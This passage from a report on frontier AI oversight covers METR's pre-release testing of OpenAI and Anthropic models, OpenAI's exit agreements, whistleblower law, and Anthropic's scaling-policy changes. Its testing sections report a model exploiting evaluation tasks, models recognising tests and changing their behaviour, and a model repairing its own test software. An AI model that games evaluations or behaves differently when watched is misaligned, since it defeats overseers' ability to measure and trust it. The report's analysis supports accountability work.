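- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research. A few more days with the same tasks would probably not have helped, because METR needed tasks that were harder to exploit, and those take time to build. The problem extends beyond Sol. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

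OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it understood the review to be a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

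METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried notice of the same condition. Its conclusions also depended on several statements from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including one that the company had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The same month, OpenAI published contract excerpts requiring outside testers to get written approval before publishing. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, though evaluators can publish freely about tests they run independently on a released model.

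METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misconduct, which suggested that the company would also notice worse behavior. However, a future model that appeared to behave better might only have learned to avoid detection. METR said a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

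### Anthropic by the same standard

Anthropic gave METR ten business days, or two calendar weeks, with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, about as long as OpenAI had given it with o3 some 17 months earlier. METR tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks. It based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

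METR (2026) had even less evidence to work with when it assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

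Anthropic has also given outsiders unfinished models. METR's November 2026 summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes observations of an early snapshot from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the summary was published. METR referred readers to a later assessment that drew on much more internal information. Anthropic could edit METR's drafts for Anthropic's recent system cards, but METR approved the final text. Formally, this gives METR more control over its words than OpenAI's terms do.

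Anthropic's testing has also shown signs of strain. In its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, the company said the model had outgrown most of its automated tests of AI research ability. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. A survey of 16 people who work for the company selling the model is a poor substitute for measurement, although people who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. In the clearest admission of haste from either company, Anthropic also volunteered that staff working under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit this.

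By September, Anthropic was relying on measurements as well as opinion. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development, and that external testing was consistent with this conclusion. METR wrote in its summary for the same card that it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment.

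Anthropic also saves time by comparing new models with old ones. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, it said that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it had found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. This is a sensible way to assess a modest upgrade, but any mistake in the Fable 5 assessment would carry over to Opus 5.

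A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic looked for this by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43 percent of transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the figure. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company offered little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Readers cannot tell how much to discount the good audit results.

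### Automated tests and frequent releases

Automation has made some testing much faster. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which is more than people could have checked by hand in any realistic testing period. OpenAI found roughly half as many signs of serious misbehavior as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Companies also release models more often, and some new models improve only slightly on earlier ones. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was only 25 minutes longer than GPT-5's. METR published summaries on four Claude models between June and November 2026. If Anthropic had tested each of them for six months, it would still have been testing one model after training several better ones.

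The slow parts of testing are mostly the ones that automation has not replaced. METR had plenty of test runs for GPT-5.6 Sol but struggled to decide which successes were genuine. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's ability to recognize tests limited what the test results could show. A company that treats each release as a minor update could also miss a large change that builds up over several releases. METR put o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half in April 2025, and even its lowest estimate for Sol, 14 months later, was 11 hours, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

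A shorter testing window is a lapse only when testers cannot do the work the company promised, or when the results arrive too late to affect the release. GPT-4o is a borderline case because the team finished its tests and had a fallback, but had to fit the tests around a release date that OpenAI's leaders had already chosen. The case against OpenAI is stronger for o3, because the company had just committed to allowing more time, and eight people said testers were getting less.

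One way to ease the time pressure on pre-release testing is to schedule outside assessments independently of launch dates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies' most capable internal models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of before each release. Periodic assessments can also catch dangers that arise while a company is using a model internally, before release.

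In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements that let four outside assessors work inside the company. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

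Confidentiality also limits what the public learns from Anthropic's version. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than in its two-week evaluations, and it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Assessments like these give evaluators more time and better information, but they aren't timed to model releases, so a company can still launch a model before the evaluators have finished.

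## Exit agreements that barred criticism

Many of the people who described rushed tests and refused computing requests at OpenAI would not give their names, some because they feared the company's exit agreement. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and threatened the equity of those who refused. Piper (2024) revealed these terms in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on Vox on 17 May, and released many of the underlying documents five days later. Anthropic had a milder version of the practice, which it acknowledged that July.

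### How the contract worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, as units that give them a stake in the company's value. Employees earn the units over several years. Equity they have earned is called "vested," and tech workers generally think of it as pay they have already received. But OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, called a tender offer.

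Vox obtained the incorporation papers of the holding company that manages OpenAI's employee equity. Under these papers, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero, and it had complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue a former employer. OpenAI's version went much further, as the excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, make clear:

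- Leavers could not make disparaging statements about OpenAI to anyone in a way likely to harm its reputation. The ban had no end date.
- They had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", so they could not reveal that they had agreed to the ban.
- If they broke the agreement, they would owe OpenAI "all damages" it suffered as a result.

Departing OpenAI employees who signed these agreements kept equity they had already earned. Because the agreements were secret, many current employees did not know what OpenAI would ask them to sign when they left.

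A hypothetical example shows how strong the pressure to sign was. Suppose an engineer who thinks OpenAI is neglecting safety leaves with $100,000 in savings and vested units worth $2 million on paper. If she signs, she can sell her units at the next tender offer, but she can never voice her concerns or explain her silence. If she refuses, OpenAI might cancel the units or exclude her from tender offers, which could leave her unable to sell for years. Even a one-in-four chance of getting nothing for the units would make the expected cost of refusing $500,000. If she signed and spoke out anyway, she would risk her savings as well as her units. She would bear the whole cost of criticism that mostly benefits the public.

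### The documents and the testimony

Piper had seen the exit agreement when she wrote her first article. She also cited Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had quit that April, who said publicly that he had not signed and had given up what would probably have become a huge sum. A spokesperson told Piper that OpenAI had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told her that, as they understood it, this was a change in policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

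Her second article drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In one separation letter, OpenAI told departing employees they had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, signed the letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the secret non-disparagement agreement.

Piper found two cases in which departing employees had seven days to sign their exit papers instead of 60. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review the papers, an OpenAI representative replied by email that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

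After another former employee declined to sign and sought a lawyer, OpenAI replaced its threat to cancel his units with a different one, writing that people who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". OpenAI could therefore have made his equity nearly worthless to him for years while truthfully saying that it had never taken back anyone's units.

The testimony leaves more room for doubt. Piper wrote that most departing employees gave in, but she published no count of how many signed or refused. She also reported no case in which OpenAI had canceled someone's equity. Kokotajlo believed he was giving up his equity, but if OpenAI's statement was accurate, the company had not taken it.

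### What Altman knew

Altman apologized the day after the first article. He wrote that the provision should never have been in any OpenAI document, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay.

But Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers on 10 April 2023. Piper found that all three signatures on the signature page were his. She asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the papers without his knowledge, and it did not directly answer.

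Altman's signatures show that he approved the papers, but he may not have read them, since chief executives sign many long documents prepared by their lawyers. Still, these clauses were unusual enough that a lawyer should have pointed them out. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment attorney, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Kwon's explanation is harder to accept, because the letter he signed stated the threat in one plain sentence.

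Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in the agreements. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI has admitted that the threat existed, and the documents show who signed it, but the claim that Altman knew remains an allegation.

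### What the release left in force

On 22 May, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also removing non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and releasing most former employees from them.

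This was a real concession, but it had several gaps:

- OpenAI did not release people whose non-disparagement agreements were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticize them. Piper said this group included Ilya Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders. If she is right about Anthropic, its founders may still have no legal right to criticize OpenAI.
- Some letters released people from the non-disparagement clause and a ban on soliciting OpenAI's staff or business, but from nothing else. One recipient worried that the secrecy clause still applied, and asked OpenAI's permission before telling anyone about the release.
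- OpenAI told some people only that it "does not intend to enforce" certain terms. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI and was METR's head of research, pointed out that her original agreement could change only through a document signed by both sides. She was unsure what legal force an email had.
- OpenAI kept control of tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. It did not promise the same treatment to people who criticized it.

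At first, outsiders could not tell how many people OpenAI had released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported a release. Piper replied that, as far as she knew, everyone who had signed after 2019 had received the email, except people with mutual agreements. People who had left earlier did not always receive it, but could get a release by asking. Her account is more convincing than the count of five, because she had spoken to many former employees and most people had little reason to announce their release. NDTV reported that Kwon also told US senators that summer that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, with some exceptions.

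### Missing evidence and doubtful enforceability

Outsiders learned of Superalignment's chip shortage and GPT-4o's hurried tests mainly from insiders. A ban on criticism suppresses such accounts but not favorable ones. If 20 people leave a company and five have serious safety concerns, only the 15 who are satisfied can say what they think. Because OpenAI's ban was secret, the public also had no reason to be suspicious when former employees stayed silent.

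Barnes, METR's head of research, had also signed the agreement. She said that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and that she had sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest. She thought the agreement had probably influenced her somewhat, however, because she wanted AI companies to trust her to keep her agreements. Nothing suggests that this distorted METR's findings, but people who relied on its work could not take the agreement into account.

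Barnes had received legal advice that the agreement as a whole was probably unenforceable. One weakness was that a contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering departing employees only what they had already earned. The company could have replied that its incorporation papers had always made the equity conditional on a release. Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had signed, thought that enforcing the agreement would have looked terrible for OpenAI, so its main effect depended on how constrained each person felt.

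The threat could still work without going to court, because a departing employee with seven days to decide and no lawyer could not count on winning a lawsuit, and OpenAI could simply exclude a critic from a tender offer.

Removing the non-disparagement clause still did not free people to describe everything they had seen. Barnes considered ordinary confidentiality agreements one of the biggest obstacles to criticism, since they cover anything an employee learns inside the company. She also cited the informal power of AI companies, which can stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. When current and former employees published an open letter about AI risks in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found their specific charges thin and suggested confidentiality agreements as one possible reason.

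### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers also filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, alleging that OpenAI's contracts were illegal. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the complaint public in July, after the newspaper obtained a follow-up letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

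The complaint was mainly about what employees could tell the government, and it covered employment contracts as well as exit papers. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
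- Employees needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- They had to keep agreements confidential even when the agreements themselves violated securities law.
- They had to give up the financial rewards that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

These SEC rules also apply to private companies such as OpenAI, according to Whistleblower Network News. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause and to fine the company for each improper agreement. They also wanted OpenAI to tell current and former employees about their right to report violations.

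*Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) called the agreements "clear violations" of federal whistleblower law, but Kohn was the whistleblowers' lawyer. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' legal right to report wrongdoing and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Its reply did not address the allegation that employees needed permission to speak to federal authorities, which would be a more serious restriction than a ban on public criticism.

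Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. Grassley (2024) asked Altman that August for copies of the revised agreements and for the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation since 2023. No ruling or penalty is publicly known, so the claim that the contracts broke the law remains an allegation.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

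In mid-2024, a critic wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June.

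McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them, but a former employee who had left in 2022 replied that the agreement had explicitly banned any mention of its existence. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was "not claiming" it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. The company released that person from the agreement entirely, but said it would continue to honor mutual agreements.

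The biggest difference from OpenAI is what people risked by refusing to sign. Anthropic is not known to have threatened anyone's vested equity, and McCandlish said it never had. Severance is extra money that companies usually offer to people they dismiss or lay off. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Anthropic dismissed an engineer with $2 million in vested shares and offered her $50,000 in severance. If she refused to sign, she would lose the $50,000 but keep her shares, whereas at OpenAI she would have had to worry about losing the shares.

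The practice was probably narrower at Anthropic too. Another employee, who left in 2023, reported never receiving such an agreement, though Anthropic has not published a count. Non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses are common in severance templates, so the company may have adopted them without much thought.

But secrecy at both companies kept outsiders from knowing which former employees had accepted money to stay quiet. Anthropic began removing its clauses nine days after OpenAI's release memo, and discussed them publicly only after the accusation on LessWrong. It deserves more credit for never putting earned pay at risk than for openness.

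## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and protection for staff who speak out

Eighteen days after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about their employers' technology. Five former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by name, as did one current and one former Google DeepMind employee. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Nobody then working at Anthropic signed, although DeepMind's Neel Nanda had worked there earlier. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

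### Risks that break no law

The signatories argued that AI companies have extensive nonpublic information about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work, but only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. The companies also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The signatories doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could change this, a description that fits both OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's trust. They wrote that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account until governments could oversee them effectively.

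Confidentiality agreements prevented employees from speaking out, and ordinary whistleblower law offered little help because it focuses on illegal activity. In 2024, federal law protected someone who reported securities fraud, but it probably did not protect someone who reported that a company was about to release a dangerous model after a week of testing, because no law required a minimum amount of testing.

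The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. Staff would not have to take the company's word that nobody could trace a report.
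3. They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly revealed confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding. The signatories agreed that staff should not unnecessarily release confidential information that is dangerous in itself, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards. They also agreed that staff should first try an adequate anonymous channel if one existed, but they did not say who would judge whether a channel was adequate or had failed. An employee and an employer will often disagree about that.

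OpenAI told reporters it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, but it did not commit to the four principles. It had set up a Safety and Security Committee a week earlier, and VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* noted that many of the company's board members were on it. The committee was therefore not the independent recipient the signatories wanted. Anthropic's closest thing to a reply was McCandlish's promise about non-disparagement terms that July.

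### Company policies and SB 53

The companies have mostly met the first principle. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms but kept control of who can sell shares in tender offers. Anthropic put its promise into the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which said that any non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause existed.

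Progress on the second principle has been slower. OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, with an anonymous hotline and a promise not to retaliate against people who report in good faith. Anthropic promised staff in its 2024 scaling policy that they could anonymously report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who carries out the policy. That officer also helps decide whether a model meets the policy's requirements, so a complaint could go to the person who approved the decision. Anthropic partly addressed this by promising that staff could take complaints about the officer's own conduct to board members.

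Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to give certain staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers or breaches of the law. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the developer must give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. It must leave out any officer or director accused in the report. Staff who win a case under these rules can recover their attorney's fees, according to the California Legislature's bill text.

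The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that all employees with contracts under California law are protected when they report a violation of SB 53. Only "covered employees", whose work is assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The institute considers it unclear who belongs to this group. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

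The risk must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*.

Suppose a risk assessor and a salesperson at a company learn that its new model gives expert help with making a biological weapon, and the company has broken none of its published rules. SB 53 protects the assessor who tells California's attorney general, but probably not the salesperson. It protects neither if they tell a newspaper. The law's list of recipients, as reproduced by CounselStack, covers the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not include journalists or independent evaluators such as METR.

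SB 53 also requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports a broken promise may now be reporting a violation of law. This partly closes the gap the signatories described. But companies write their own frameworks, and if a company promises less, its staff have fewer violations to report.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider the bill the strongest proposal so far. They point out that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

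They apply it to the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who saw the risk in advance and told a government body. Under SB 53, a covered employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger could reach the catastrophic threshold or that OpenAI had violated the law. Grassley's bill would require only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger. It would also bar contracts that force staff to take future disputes to private arbitration, where the public rarely hears of them.

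In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill and extended them to contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act has its own version. None of these proposals is known to have become law by early December 2026. Quick passage looks difficult, since Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats take over the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Any bill the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

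The fourth principle remains unmet. Neither company is known to have promised not to punish someone who reveals confidential information after other channels fail, and SB 53 does not require it. The part of the second principle about an independent organization is also unmet. In October 2026, a public dispute arose over whether OpenAI honors the third principle, a culture of open criticism.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

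OpenAI fired three safety staff around the start of that month. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to the CBS News article *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

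Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its outside investigation of the attack. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and the IT department had not finished removing it after she told them she no longer needed it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports both accounts, along with the trio's denial that they had leaked to the press concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

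In a joint letter on 8 October, the three fired researchers said the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. They also worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI has not reduced access for every outside auditor, since it signed agreements with four embedded assessors the following month. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it gave no more specific reason.

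A similar dispute had arisen in January, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. An outsider would find it equally hard to rule out. Both dismissals may have been justified, but staff who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong may still decide it is safest to keep quiet.

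### Public resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and, in posts on X, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees, who still had jobs to lose, publicly agreed with him.

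Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. It had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", and later that month Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down.

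Coxon offers much less evidence about Anthropic than the attention he received suggests. Of his three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, he had spent only four months at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was concerned about the future, and Mills (2026) quotes him in *Scoop* as saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His resignation is therefore a warning about incentives and does not document a safety lapse.

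David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

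He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this method "guarantees periodic failures". He also argued that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. The Hugging Face attack was one of his examples. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That doesn't answer him, because a company can improve its safeguards after every failure and still have a worse failure next time.

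### Leaving or staying

Five days after Robinson's essay, Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. He had endorsed the 2024 letter, which asked companies to make it safer for their employees to speak out. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio doubts that governments will regulate in time. He also says he once avoided the arguments about AI's dangers so that he could keep doing work he loved, and asks researchers to consider whether they are doing the same.

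Bengio has a stake in the answer. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and told readers that it needs "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. He presents its lack of shareholders as a safeguard, much as OpenAI's founders did for OpenAI in 2015.

He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all insiders' access to information and resources. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes another reason former colleagues gave, which was that less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. Experience at OpenAI offers some support for this, since five of Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team's computing shortages got worse after Sutskever stopped coming to work. Outside testers also depend on insiders to tell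 them what happened, as Korbak's role with METR shows.

But the replacement argument can justify staying in almost any circumstances, because one can always imagine a worse successor. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and kept working, even when they thought it might spiral out of control. Staying does the most good when employees can delay a launch, win resources for safety research or tell evaluators something they would otherwise miss. It is harder to defend when management routinely overrules their warnings.

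Benton took a middle course by leaving Anthropic to join METR. That keeps some of the expertise in use without adding to the company's research. But METR depends on companies for access, so it would lose much of its value if everyone who cared about safety left those companies.

### How far to trust insiders

People who resign in public don't represent a company's staff as a whole. Satisfied employees rarely post about it, which makes the company look worse than it is, but employees who fear dismissal or a confidentiality claim also stay silent, which makes it look better. Two of Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees agreed with Coxon, but for these reasons that is weak evidence of how common his view is.

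Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He was responding to skeptics who think that talk of dangerous AI makes the products seem more powerful. By that logic he might still gain from his OpenAI equity, but he attacked OpenAI too, and the simpler reading is that he gave up money to say what he believed. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public that September and had strong reason to reassure investors, while employees who stayed had equity to protect.

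Testimony against a person's own interest deserves more weight. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic when he agreed with Coxon. Benton, who used to report to Hubinger, says Hubinger is sincere in putting the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. This is good evidence that senior safety staff are frightened, but much weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because working at an AI company does not give anyone data on human extinction.

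Insiders are most useful when they point to evidence others can check. Kokotajlo's account of OpenAI's exit terms was persuasive partly because he had refused to sign, with nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, but the leaked contracts and signatures forced OpenAI to respond. No comparable documents have emerged about the October dismissals. OpenAI has not published its investigation, and Korbak says he never received its reasons in writing.

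## Anthropic's changes to its scaling policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic keeps every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on its website, so outsiders can track the changes. It published four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, numbered 1.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. Critics accused the company of quietly dropping promises, and the texts support part of that accusation.

### How the first policy worked

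Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its scaling policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. The policy covered catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

- ASL-1 was for models that obviously pose no such risk, such as a chess program.
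- ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are too unreliable to be useful. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, here.
- ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show a low-level ability to operate on their own.
- ASL-4 was for more dangerous models still, and Anthropic put off defining it.

Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures mainly protected a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Deployment measures limited what users could do with the model. Anthropic had to have the ASL-3 containment measures ready before training an ASL-3 model, and the deployment measures ready before releasing one. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling" or delay the release. It also promised to manage its finances so that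 it could afford a pause.

Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It would test at least every three months, and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the warning threshold so that a model at that level would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. For example, if the warning threshold were 100 units, the danger threshold would be 600. A model that showed no warning signs at 99 units would be tested again by 396, so Anthropic would see the warning in time to stop. This works only if the tests detect everything the model can do and the danger threshold is in fact six times higher.

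### Who could change it

Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since version 2.0, the policy has also specified that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The Trust has no veto under this rule, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

A company clarifies one of its own rules when it settles what a duty means without reducing it, weakens the rule when it amends it to reduce a duty, and breaks the rule when it fails to meet a duty that still applies. These definitions are generous to Anthropic, because a company that always amends a rule in time will never break it. A weakening made just before a duty would have applied therefore deserves nearly as much scrutiny as a breach.

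### The promise to define ASL-4

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Once its tests gave an ASL-3 warning, it would pause training until it had described the capabilities that make a model ASL-4 and the tests for detecting them. This would stop the company from choosing its next limit while already building a model that might cross it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, replaced this promise in October 2024. The company said it would add ASL-4 capability thresholds to the policy and check any ASL-3 model against them before deploying it. This moved the deadline from before training to before release. Anthropic also stopped promising to specify the tests in advance.

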